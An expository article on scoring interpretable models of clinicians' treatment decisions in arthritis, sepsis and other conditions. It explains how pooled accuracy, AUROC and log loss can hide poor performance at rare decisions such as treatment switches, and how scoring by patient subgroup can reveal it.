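# Evaluating models of clinical treatment decisions by patient subgroup, critical state and treatment stage

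## Models of treatment decisions and how they are usually scored

A clinical policy model is a statistical model that takes a description of a patient at the moment of a decision and gives a probability for each treatment the clinician could choose. Researchers fit these models to patient registries and hospital records, usually for conditions that require many treatment decisions over time. Decisions come months apart in rheumatoid arthritis, while doses can change every few hours in sepsis. Some policy models describe what clinicians do, and others recommend what clinicians should do. For both kinds, the main score reported is usually an average over all patients and all decisions.

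### One patient, five visits

Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, describe an invented patient with rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease that inflames the joints. The patient has a visit once a year from age 65. At each visit, the clinician records a disease activity score, on which 10 separates low from moderate activity, notes whether the patient has cancer, and chooses methotrexate, a TNF inhibitor, a JAK inhibitor or a combination of them.

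| Visit | Age | Disease activity | Cancer | Treatment chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65 | 4.7 | no | TNF inhibitor |
| 2 | 66 | 10.5 | yes | methotrexate |
| 3 | 67 | 7.2 | yes | methotrexate |
| 4 | 68 | 8.4 | no | methotrexate + TNF inhibitor |
| 5 | 69 | 9.1 | no | (the model has to predict this) |

Each visit is a stage, numbered t. The observations at stage t are X_t and the treatment chosen is the action, A_t. The history H_t is everything on record when the clinician decides:

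H_t = (X_1, A_1, …, X_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, X_t)

At visit 5, the history contains five sets of observations and four treatments. The result of each treatment enters the history with the next visit's observations. Visits 2 and 4 are treatment switches because the recorded treatment differs from the previous one, while visit 3 is a repeat.

The patient's state, S_t, is the information in the history, H_t, that the clinician relied on. The modeller cannot observe this state directly, so approximates it from the history as S_t = f(H_t) and estimates p(A_t | S_t), the probability of treatment A_t for a patient in state S_t.

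The behaviour policy (μ) is the pattern of treatment choices across all clinicians and patients in the data. If a third of clinicians would add a TNF inhibitor for a patient like this one and the rest would wait, the behaviour policy gives the addition a probability of one third, even though no clinician chooses at random. A target policy (π) is an alternative that someone wants to assess before using it. One example is the rule "methotrexate plus a TNF inhibitor whenever the score is above 10, otherwise no change". It differs from the recorded treatment at visit 2, when the clinician stopped the TNF inhibitor, and at visit 4. The data do not show how the patient would have fared under the rule.

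### Describing practice and recommending treatment

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) borrows terms from economics to distinguish descriptive policy models, which capture behaviour as it is, from normative ones, which specify the best behaviour. They are easy to confuse because both can take the form p(A_t | S_t) and be derived from the same records.

The AI Clinician is a model that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients using reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For every four-hour block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose for each of two treatments. A model that recommends treatment is supposed to depart from clinicians'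 decisions where that helps, so a poor match with their recorded decisions is not by itself a fault, as it would be in a descriptive model.

It is also wrong to infer that treatment was good because a model predicted it accurately. Many arthritis patients who would benefit from a biologic drug wait months or years for one, according to *First-line biologic and targeted synthetic DMARDs versus methotrexate in early rheumatoid arthritis*. In England and Wales, only 9% of patients diagnosed in 2022 had moved up to a biologic or similar drug within a year. Part of the delay is official policy, since UK guidance recommends these drugs only after two conventional drugs have failed. A model that predicted "no biologic within the year" for all these patients would be right 91% of the time, but that wouldn't show that waiting helped them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines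 for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that badly used systems can "replicate bad practices rather than improve them".

A model of the behaviour policy has three main uses. The first is explanation, where people read the fitted model to learn how clinicians decide. In *Poetree*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) hope this will help reduce unwarranted variation between regions and institutions. The second is standardisation, where the treatments that clinicians choose most often in each state become the recommended ones. The third is off-policy evaluation, where analysts use the model's probabilities to reweight recorded outcomes to estimate how a target policy would have performed.

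Standardisation turns a description of what clinicians do into a recommendation. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) propose its simplest form, which is always to give the treatment that the behaviour model rates most probable. They argue that the records pool the judgement of many clinicians, and that analysts can estimate the results of a policy with some confidence when it is close to current practice. They do not promise that the policy will beat current practice. Where the most common choice is to wait too long, the rule seems likely to extend that delay to everyone.

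### Arthritis and sepsis care

The arthritis drugs discussed here are called disease-modifying antirheumatic drugs (DMARDs). Conventional DMARDs include methotrexate. Biologic DMARDs are either TNF inhibitors or non-TNF biologics. JAK inhibitors are the main targeted synthetic DMARDs. The 2025 update of the *EULAR recommendations for the management of rheumatoid arthritis*, the European guideline, advises methotrexate first, then a biologic if the response is insufficient after three to six months. JAK inhibitors are an option only after a review of cardiovascular, cancer and clotting risks. If the first biologic fails, the guideline allows any other, so clinicians have a wide choice from that point.

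For their arthritis task, Matsson and colleagues used 4,391 patients from a US registry, starting each sequence at the first biologic or targeted drug. They sorted treatments into eight classes: conventional drugs only; a TNF inhibitor, a non-TNF biologic or a JAK inhibitor, each either alone or in combination; and no DMARD. The records stop in December 2021, so a model fitted to them describes practice under older guidance, which still recommended weighing a patient's risk factors before adding a biologic.

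Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. Besides antibiotics, treatment includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. If fluids alone cannot keep blood pressure up, the patient is in septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. The guideline panel of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours for patients in shock or with poor circulation, and vasopressors if low blood pressure persists after the first fluids. If circulation is still poor after that much fluid, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to giving more. It rates the certainty of the evidence behind each of these suggestions as low or very low, so two competent clinicians can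 easily treat the same patient differently.

Researchers turn treatment decisions into a prediction task by dividing up to 72 hours of a patient's stay into four-hour steps and the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each. Each combination of a fluid level and a vasopressor level is one action, giving 25 possible actions. Clinicians use these actions very unevenly. In the records used in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, they gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and no vasopressor about 85% of the time.

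### From history to state

A patient's history gets longer with every decision, but most simple models need an input of fixed size, so the modeller has to choose what to keep. Five common choices would keep the following from the arthritis patient's history at visit 5.

| State built from | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Current observations, X_t | age 69, score 9.1, no cancer |
| Previous treatment, A_{t−1} | methotrexate + TNF inhibitor |
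| A window of three visits | scores 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1; cancer at visit 3; the treatments chosen at visits 2, 3 and 4 |
| Running totals and maxima | highest score 10.5; cancer at two visits; methotrexate chosen three times, TNF inhibitor twice, JAK inhibitor never |
| A learned summary | a list of numbers computed from the whole sequence |

The window no longer includes the peak score of 10.5 or the fact that the patient began on a TNF inhibitor alone. The totals include both drugs but not their order. Modellers often combine several of these, for example current observations, previous treatment and totals.

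Another difficulty with windows is that there are no earlier visits to fill them at the start of care. For these first decisions, Matsson and colleagues assumed a default previous treatment, which was conventional DMARD therapy in arthritis and a dose of zero in sepsis.

A learned summary usually comes from a recurrent neural network, which processes the visits in order and updates a list of numbers at each one. It can in principle retain any information, but the numbers have no clinical meaning of their own. Two designs are meant to keep the final step readable. Pace and colleagues use a decision tree in which each leaf supplies both a treatment probability and a summary that feeds into the tree at the next visit. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to turn the past into weights, which a simple formula applies to the current observations.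 A clinician can read the weights for the current visit but can't see how the network produced them.

Leaving a variable out of the state can do more harm than a slightly worse prediction. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill sepsis patients, who may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse because they were sicker to begin with. If the state omits severity, early fluids look harmful. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome, and off-policy evaluation requires a state that includes all confounders. Data on treatments and outcomes cannot confirm that they are all there, so someone with clinical knowledge has to examine the model and judge whether any are missing. This is one reason to want a model people can read.

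### What makes a model interpretable

A model is interpretable if a person can follow all or part of its calculation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) covers three types of interpretable model that recur in this field.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and each path through them ends in a leaf that holds the probabilities. One of Matsson's trees estimates the chance that an arthritis patient switches treatment as 11% over all decisions, 33% for patients on conventional drugs only, and 46% if their disease activity is also high. A rheumatologist can quickly check these estimates against experience. In a tree with a hundred leaves, the individual paths may still be readable, but hardly anyone could understand the whole tree.

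Logistic regression multiplies each feature of the state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights show which features make a treatment more likely and how strongly. This works best with few features and two options. With more options, each one has its own set of weights, so the sepsis task needs 25 sets.

A prototype model compares the patient with a small number of real patients from the training data and calculates its probabilities from the similarities. A doctor can look at the matching cases and disagree that they resemble the patient. But the similarity measure typically depends on a neural network, so only part of the model can be inspected.

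### The usual scores

Suppose a model gives the arthritis patient at visit 5 a probability of 0.7 of staying on the combination, 0.2 of taking methotrexate alone and 0.1 for all other options combined.

Accuracy is the share of decisions at which the model's most probable treatment matches the one on record. It ignores how probable the model considered that treatment, so a correct prediction made with a narrow lead over the alternatives counts the same as one made with a probability of 0.99. Accuracy can also make a poor model look good when one choice is much more common than the others. In sepsis, a model that always predicts "no vasopressor" is right about 85% of the time without using any information about the patient.

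AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model rated the combination more likely at a randomly chosen decision where the clinician prescribed it than at a randomly chosen decision where the clinician did not. It depends only on the order of the model's probabilities, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. A model without predictive ability scores 0.5, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) notes, and a perfect one scores 1. With more than two treatments, analysts commonly compute an AUROC for each treatment against all the others and average them.

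Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, which AUROC does not. If a model is well calibrated, clinicians chose a treatment in about 70% of the decisions where the model gave it a probability of about 0.7. The expected calibration error groups predictions of similar size, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The static calibration error, a version for many treatments, does this for each treatment separately. Good calibration is also not enough on its own, because a model that gave every patient the overall treatment frequencies would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell patients apart.

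Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded treatment. If the patient stays on the combination, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the clinician goes back to methotrexate alone, it is 1.61. A treatment that the model had put at 1% would give a loss of 4.61, so log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Many policy models, including logistic regression, are fitted by minimising log loss.

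All four scores measure closeness to the record. Pooled over every patient and decision, any of them is a measure of aggregate fit. Policy value is a different sort of quantity, the total reward that patients would collect on average if clinicians followed the policy:

V = E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T]

Here R_t is the reward at stage t and T is the last stage. In arthritis, the reward might be the fall in disease activity between visits. In sepsis, it is often positive for survival and negative for death. For the behaviour policy, the average total reward in the records is a direct estimate. No such records exist for a target policy, so the analyst has to reweight outcomes from patients treated under the behaviour policy.

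The reweighting can give an obviously terrible policy an excellent estimated value. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a policy that withholds all treatment from critically ill sepsis patients. Clinicians almost never do that, so hardly any critical patient's record matches the policy, and the weights on those patients shrink towards zero. Most of the deaths are among these patients, so the average nearly excludes deaths, which raises the policy's estimated value.

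## How one overall score can hide failures

A policy model can have a high aggregate fit and still fail at the decisions someone needs it for. The argument has four premises:

1. Pooled accuracy is an average over strata in which each stratum counts in proportion to how often it occurs.
2. How often a kind of decision occurs is a poor guide to how much depends on it.
3. A model's errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of decision.
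4. Some uses of a model depend on kinds of decision that are rare.

The averaging is plain arithmetic. If stratum g makes up a share w_g of all decisions and the model is right in a fraction a_g of them, then

accuracy = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_G a_G

The formula also limits how much the average can hide. If a model is right 95% of the time overall, its errors make up 5% of all decisions. It must therefore be right at least half the time in a stratum that contains 10% of decisions, but it could be wrong every time in a stratum that contains 5% or less.

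Rare treatment decisions can matter more clinically than common ones. In sepsis, a model gets as much credit for predicting one of the many four-hour blocks without a vasopressor as for predicting the block in which a patient went into shock and the clinician started the drug.

Whether the rare decisions matter depends on what the model is used for. A model that is right only when rheumatologists keep a patient on the same drug can't show what makes them change drugs. Off-policy evaluation multiplies probabilities over a patient's treatment stages, so one badly wrong probability distorts the weight on that patient's whole record.

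A pooled accuracy score can hide failures unless errors are spread evenly across strata. Most patients stay on their current treatment, so repetition is the easiest pattern for a model to learn, and errors may cluster among patients who switch. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson and colleagues found that the previous treatment dominated the upper part of a decision tree fitted to arthritis records. Another of their trees, which predicts only whether a patient switches, estimated a chance of switching below 7% for one large group.

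### Accuracy when most patients stay on the same drug

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 visits, patients switch treatment at 100. One model always predicts the previous treatment. Another predicts the right new treatment at 50 of the 100 switches, but also predicts a switch at 60 of the 900 visits where treatment did not change.

| | Copying model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right at the 900 repeats | 900 | 840 |
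| Right at the 100 switches | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |

The copying model has higher accuracy even though it gets every switch wrong. A model is more accurate than copying only if its correct switches outnumber its false alarms. Ranking models by accuracy assumes that all errors are equally bad. The second model avoids 50 failures at switches but adds 60 false alarms, so it is the better model if a failure at a switch is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

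A model with better probabilities may still rank the same treatment first. Matsson's switching tree gave one group of arthritis patients a 46% chance of changing treatment. Even if that figure is exactly right, the current treatment is still the most probable next one. In any group where the chance of a switch is below one half, a model with perfectly correct probabilities has the same accuracy as one that always predicts the current treatment will continue.

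Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a measure proper if, on average, no model can score better than the one with the correct probabilities. They class accuracy as improper at any decision threshold other than 0.5 or the overall frequency of the event. At 0.5, no model can be more accurate on average than the correct one, but a copying rule can be equally accurate, as in the arthritis case. If a clinic wanted to review every patient with at least a 20% chance of switching, the threshold would be 0.2, and accuracy could rank a worse model first.

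Researchers who train robots and driving software on human demonstrations call this the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a car waiting at a red light. The demonstrator's action stays the same until the light turns green, so a policy that repeats the last action makes only one mistake in the whole recording, but the car never moves when that policy controls it.

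Wen and colleagues also argue that training will favour the copying policy when the action changes less often than the best-performing policy makes errors. The 1,000 visits meet this condition, with switches at 10% and an error of 11% for the second model. They admit that the argument is not fully rigorous, but it explains why noisy, hard-to-predict decisions make training more likely to favour copying. Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the problem, because they contain the same repetition. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), training and validation loss are both low in these cases, while performance in use is poor.

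The parallel with medicine is only partial. A model that describes practice receives the treatment the clinician gave at the previous visit, so its mistakes do not affect its later inputs. If the model is instead used to standardise practice, and clinicians follow its recommendation to continue a treatment, that treatment becomes the "previous treatment" at the next visit. The model's mistakes can then affect its later inputs, much as the car's do.

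### AUROC when the strata differ in frequency

Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not reward a model for favouring the more common class, but pooling patient groups still affects it. Suppose 100 arthritis patients were on a TNF inhibitor at their last visit and 100 were not. At the current visit, clinicians prescribe one to 90 patients in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that uses only the previous treatment gives everyone in the first group a 0.9 probability of being prescribed one, and everyone in the second group a probability of 0.1.

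Within each stratum, all the scores are tied. The model cannot tell who stops the drug or who starts it, and its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the strata gives 100 patients who received the drug and 100 who did not, which makes 10,000 pairs:

| Patient who received the drug was | Patient who did not was | Pairs | Credit per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| already on it | not on it | 8,100 | 1 |
| already on it | already on it | 900 | ½ |
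| not on it | not on it | 900 | ½ |
| not on it | already on it | 100 | 0 |

The credits add up to 9,000, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the general formula. For two groups, 0 and 1, overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC within each group and two cross-group AUROCs, which compare positive cases from one group with negative cases from the other. Each term's weight is the share of all positives that are in the group supplying its positives, times the share of all negatives that are in the group supplying its negatives. Here the cross-group comparisons make up 82% of the weight, and nearly all of them are easy.

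So an improvement within the strata barely changes the pooled AUROC. If a better model raised AUROC from 0.5 to 0.8 in both strata, while still scoring everyone in the first above everyone in the second, the pooled figure would rise only from 0.90 to 0.954. Checking calibration would not reveal the weaker model's failure either, because that model is perfectly calibrated: it predicts 0.9 where 90% received the drug and 0.1 where 10% did.

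The AUROC of 0.90 is still correct. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading when events are rare, because it is meant to measure only how well a model separates people with the event from people without it. The previous treatment does separate these 200 patients well, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model can predict who stops or starts treatment.

### Four tasks and eight ways to describe a patient

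The comparison of history representations by Matsson and colleagues shows how strong the previous treatment can be in real records. They modelled four kinds of decision:

| Task | Patients | Decision | Options | Median stages per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected Alzheimer's disease | 1,605 | whether to order an MRI scan | 2 | 3 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 4,391 | class of DMARD | 8 | 5 |
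| Sepsis | 20,932 | doses of fluids and vasopressors | 25 | 13 |
| COPD in intensive care | 7,977 | doses of fluids and sedatives | 25 | 18 |

COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. The Alzheimer's "treatment" is a diagnostic test, which turns out to matter.

They built seven states by hand from current observations, previous treatments and running totals, and used the full history as an eighth. On the hand-built states they fitted logistic regression, decision trees and a plain neural network, plus a points-based risk score for Alzheimer's only. On the full history they fitted a prototype model, a recurrent decision tree of the kind Pace and colleagues proposed, and a recurrent neural network. They also fitted contextualized policy recovery on the full history, but only for Alzheimer's, because it handles only two options. The plain and recurrent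 neural networks are black boxes, included as benchmarks for how well a model can perform on these data.

For each combination, Matsson and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for testing and 20% of the rest for validation. They trained five candidate models with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the best validation score, and measured its AUROC and calibration error on the test data. They repeated this on five different splits and averaged the results. The table gives pooled test AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance, with the range across model types. The totals are sums over the patient's history.

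| State | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | COPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current observations | 53.9–56.2 | 58.8–61.7 | 78.2–84.1 | 74.7–78.8 |
| Previous treatment | 52.0–53.9 | 94.7 | 88.0–91.1 | 92.9–95.0 |
| Both | 53.4–56.8 | 95.6–96.1 | 91.3–94.7 | 94.0–96.0 |
| Running totals | 63.0–64.9 | 90.5–94.0 | 84.6–89.1 | 89.3–93.5 |
| Both, plus totals | 63.7–65.8 | 96.1–96.9 | 91.9–95.3 | 94.7–96.7 |
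| The same, plus one earlier visit | 63.4–66.0 | 96.0–96.9 | 92.2–95.5 | 94.7–96.8 |
| The same, plus two earlier visits | 62.9–66.8 | 96.0–96.7 | 92.3–95.5 | 94.7–96.8 |
| Full history | 62.8–68.7 | 90.0–96.8 | 77.0–95.7 | 81.9–96.5 |

The recurrent decision tree has the lowest value in every range in the last row. Apart from that model, the full history and the richer hand-built states give similar results, and the best interpretable model is close to the recurrent neural network in every task. Matsson and colleagues conclude that interpretable policy modelling is viable, and the table supports this conclusion for pooled fit.

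The arthritis column is odd, though, because a model given only the class of drug the patient was on reaches 94.7 with any of the three model types. A model given 33 variables covering the patient's current disease activity, age, other illnesses and insurance, but not the previous treatment, reaches at most 61.7. Combining all the inputs adds about two points to the score from the previous treatment alone. Calibration doesn't reveal this either, since the tree and regression given only the previous treatment have an error of 0.4%, which is tied for the lowest in the arthritis task and half that of the recurrent neural network.

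The two points may contain most of what a model can learn about who changes treatment, for the same reason that a large gain within the TNF strata moved the pooled score so little. Someone choosing a model from these figures could miss this and reasonably decide that the other variables are not worth collecting. Matsson and colleagues questioned the figure themselves, asking whether treatment must depend on more than the previous choice. When they broke the results down, they found that the previous treatment predicted the next one poorly for sepsis patients whose condition was changing fast and for those in the first hours of care.

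The Alzheimer's column shows that copying the previous decision is not always a good strategy. The previous decision gives 52.0 to 53.9, barely above chance, even though the state includes the result of any earlier scan. Clinicians have a reason to continue a drug that works, but having ordered one scan is not generally a reason to order another. Running totals help much more. Even the best model reaches only 68.7, so the overall score does not hide the model's weakness in this task. Matsson and colleagues suggest that the low score may reflect differences between institutions and practitioners.

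### Predicting seventeen drug classes at once

A more recent Alzheimer's model predicts actual prescriptions. Brady and Yeh (2026), in *ALPACA*, built a simulator in which learned policies treat artificial patients. For comparison, they trained a neural network to imitate clinicians, using records of 1,905 patients from the same Alzheimer's research programme. At each visit, the network predicts yes or no for each of 17 medication classes, such as statins, antidepressants and Alzheimer's drugs, with "no medication" counted as one of the 17.

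On held-out patients, the network agreed with the clinicians on 91% of these yes-or-no answers. It matched all 17 at only 19.9% of visits, so its full prescription differed from theirs about four times out of five. If errors were independent across classes, 91% agreement on each would give 0.91^17, or about 20%, for the full set.

Their F1 scores reveal more about which answers are wrong. For one drug class,

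F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the prescriptions the model correctly predicted, FP its false alarms and FN the prescriptions it missed. Correct "no" answers don't enter, so a model cannot score well by saying no to everything. Micro F1 adds up the counts for all classes before applying the formula, which lets common drugs dominate. Macro F1 works out each class separately and takes a plain average. Brady and Yeh report a micro F1 of 0.487 and a macro F1 of 0.104. An average of 0.104 over 17 classes is what a model would get by predicting fewer than two of them perfectly and never getting the other fifteen right. They attribute the low figure to underprediction of rare medications.

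A model that answered no every time could have matched the 91%. Together with the micro F1, that figure implies roughly 0.7 correctly predicted prescriptions and 1.5 errors per visit. Clinicians must therefore have answered yes to between about 0.7 and 2.3 classes per visit, depending on how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. Always answering no would have agreed with them on between 87% and 96% of the answers.

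F1 is the only one of the 32 measures Van Calster and colleagues reviewed that is neither proper nor clearly focused on statistical or clinical value. Even a model with correct probabilities would seldom predict a drug that few patients take, just as it would seldom predict a switch, so a low macro F1 does not prove that the probabilities are bad. Brady and Yeh call the probabilities well calibrated, which seems generous for an expected calibration error of 0.107, an average gap of almost 11 percentage points between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

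The best learned policy earned an average total reward of 3.38 in the simulator, compared with −13.72 for the model that imitates clinicians. The reward tracks changes in memory scores. Part of the gap could come from prescriptions that real clinicians write but the imitation model leaves out.

### The objection from proper scores

A statistician could accept both worked examples but argue that they show problems with accuracy and AUROC, not with overall scores in general. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines a strictly proper score as one whose expected value is best only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Log loss is one such score. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every state its own probabilities, the model with the lowest pooled log loss is also the best in every stratum.

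Pooled log loss is an average over states, weighted by how often each occurs. A fully flexible model can improve its probabilities in one state without making them worse in any other, so minimising the average also minimises the loss in each state. A rare state has a small weight, but the weight doesn't change which probabilities minimise its loss.

There is also evidence that the result roughly holds outside the ideal case. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, fitted ordinary models to census data and to records of defendants awaiting trial. The models were fairly close to calibrated within many different groups, including groups whose label the model never saw. They also proved a limit on how far calibration can be off in a group:

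average gap in the group ≤ 2 √(excess loss / (κ × the group's share of cases))

The excess loss is the difference in average loss between the model and an ideal model that is also given group membership. κ is a constant that depends on the loss, and is 1 for squared error. With an excess squared error of 0.001, the gap cannot exceed about 0.09 in a group that makes up half the cases. The limit rises to 0.20 for a group of 10% and to 0.63 for a group of 1%, which is hardly a guarantee. These are worst cases, but they show that a good overall loss gives the weakest guarantee for small groups.

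Small interpretable models do not meet the flexibility condition. Suppose 900 stable patients each have a 5% chance of switching and 100 unstable ones a 55% chance, and a very small tree has to put them all in one leaf. Predicting 10% for everyone gives the lowest pooled log loss. That is nearly right for the stable patients but far too low for the unstable ones, raising their log loss from a possible 0.69 to 1.31. With equal numbers of stable and unstable patients, the best single prediction would be 30%. So when a model cannot fit every stratum, how well it fits each one depends on how common that stratum is. Logistic regression makes similar compromises when it applies one weight to a variable that matters more in some patients than in others. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) likewise notes that a rain forecast may have the smallest overall error and still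 be bad on days in September.

Flexible models need a lot of data, and real data are limited. In *Pragmatic Policy Development*, Matsson and colleagues compared a single decision tree with a combination of three, one each for the first treatment, whether to switch and what to switch to. In a cohort of 1,565 arthritis patients, the combination raised average AUROC over 50 splits from 92.0 to 94.9 and cut calibration error from 2.7% to 1.3%, so the single tree had clearly not found the best available probabilities. A recurrent neural network had the full history and should be able to represent anything the three trees can, but its AUROC was only 91.8. With unlimited data, it should have done at least as well as the three trees. Rare strata suffer most from a shortage of data because they give a model few cases to learn from.

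Selecting between fitted models by another metric can also undo the benefit of a proper score. In the four-task comparison, Matsson and colleagues trained the neural networks by minimising log loss but chose among the five candidates by AUROC on the validation data. According to their appendix, the criterion for sepsis and COPD was accuracy. Selecting by accuracy would have favoured the copying model in the 1,000 visits. When most of the pairs that AUROC compares come from different strata, it gives little weight to skill within each stratum, so chance differences in the validation data can easily determine which model is chosen.

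The model that predicts best overall can still be wrong for some subgroups, whatever type of model is used and however much data there is. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best model for the pooled data is also the best for each subgroup only if knowing a patient's subgroup adds nothing to the prediction beyond the model's inputs. If two hospitals treat identical patients differently and the inputs don't include the hospital, the best pooled model predicts a blend of the two practices and is wrong about both.

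Whether a visit counts as a switch depends on the treatment the clinician chose, which is what the model has to predict. Lerch and colleagues use an artificial forecasting problem to show what can go wrong when forecasts are scored only on selected outcomes. Across all outcomes, an ideal forecast had an average error of 0.64, against 2.51 for one that was deliberately far too high. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, a model that gave every arthritis patient a 90% chance of switching would look excellent if the analyst scored it only at switches. So a poor result at switches does not by itself show that the model's probabilities are wrong.

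Even when all the conditions hold, they guarantee only the best prediction the state allows, which may not be good enough. If the small tree had been able to separate the stable patients from the unstable ones, its log loss would still have been 0.20 for the stable patients and 0.69 for the unstable ones, because a 55% chance is close to a coin toss. More generally, Pfohl and colleagues note that optimal models usually perform differently across subgroups. No model using the same state could be expected to do better on the unstable patients, but anyone planning to use the model on them would still need to know how poorly it predicts for that group, and the pooled loss of 0.25 does not show this.

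## Scoring by patient subgroup

To score a policy model on a subgroup, an analyst calculates the usual measures using only the treatment decisions for test patients in that subgroup. What the result means depends on how the analyst defined the subgroup, especially whether a patient's membership could have been known when the clinician chose the treatment.

### Three ways to define a subgroup

| Subgroup defined by | Examples | Known at the time of the decision? | Question it can answer |
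| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts fixed at the start | age, sex, hospital, severity on admission | yes | For which patients is the model good enough to use? |
| The later course | speed of recovery, length of stay, survival | no | In what kinds of illness did the model go wrong? |
| An algorithm's search | a combination of age, test results and past drugs | yes, if the search uses only such facts | Are there differences that nobody thought to look for? |

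Subgroups defined by facts fixed at the start of care, such as age, are the most useful for deciding where to use a model. If a model fits patients over 80 poorly, a hospital can choose not to use it for them, because staff know every patient's age on arrival.

Researchers can also use these facts to look for unequal care. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) set out to compare sepsis treatment by sex, race, insurance and guideline period. They fitted a model to one group's records and applied it to another's. A model fitted to men, for example, estimates what clinicians would have given a man in the same recorded condition as each woman. If the women consistently received something else, clinicians may be treating the sexes differently.

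The results they report are more limited, consisting of a pooled AUROC of 0.83 for dose levels and plots of average doses. In the plots, women generally received less vasopressor than men, and dosing also differed by race. The plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were, so they can't show whether these differences came from clinical practice or from severity of illness. An equally good fit for both sexes wouldn't rule out unequal care either, because a model that has sex among its inputs can predict unequal treatment very accurately.

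Grouping patients by how their illness later progressed is useful for finding a model's faults after the fact. A poor score among patients who deteriorated may help a developer identify which information the model lacks, but it doesn't help a doctor at the bedside, who can't yet know which patients will deteriorate.

An algorithm can search for groups that nobody specified in advance. *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (Lim, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding the kinds of patient doctors disagree about most. The last part of this section explains the method, which is relevant to interpreting a low score.

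Any of these definitions can produce very small groups, especially when analysts combine several characteristics, and scores from small groups are noisy. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a method for getting usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

### Sepsis patients grouped by how fast they changed

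The most detailed subgroup results for a treatment-policy model come from the sepsis task in Matsson and colleagues' comparison of history representations. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, is the source of their patient grouping. The grouping uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure. A higher score means the patient is in more danger. The analyst calculates the average rate at which each patient's score changed over the stay and assigns the patient to one of six intervals of that rate.

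The last two columns below come from Luo and colleagues, who also divided each group by how much the rate of change fluctuated. These columns show the average total reward under the clinicians' own treatment. A patient who left hospital alive counted as 100 and one who died as −100, with a small discount for time.

| Group | Average rate of change in NEWS2 | Reward, less fluctuation | Reward, more fluctuation |
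| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below −0.4 (improving fast) | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| 2 | −0.4 to −0.15 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| 3 | −0.15 to 0 | 65.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.15 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.4 | 57.5 | 45.8 |
| 6 | above 0.4 (worsening fast) | 23.0 | 28.4 |

The rewards show that this partly groups patients by outcome. Dying patients tend to have rising scores, so many of the deaths are in group 6.

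A patient can have an average rate near zero without being stable. For example, someone whose score rose by six points and then fell by six has an average of zero and belongs to group 4. Luo and colleagues separated such patients from stable ones by how much their scores fluctuated. Matsson and colleagues omitted this step, so their middle groups contain both stable patients and some whose scores fluctuated widely.

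Length of stay also affects which group a patient falls into. A rise of three points over twelve four-hour steps is 0.25 per step, which would put the patient in group 5, while the same rise over five steps is 0.6 per step, which would put the patient in group 6. The extreme groups therefore probably contain more short stays, in which first decisions make up a larger share of the total. Matsson and colleagues had to assume a previous dose of zero for first decisions, so a model that relies on the previous dose is at a further disadvantage in these groups.

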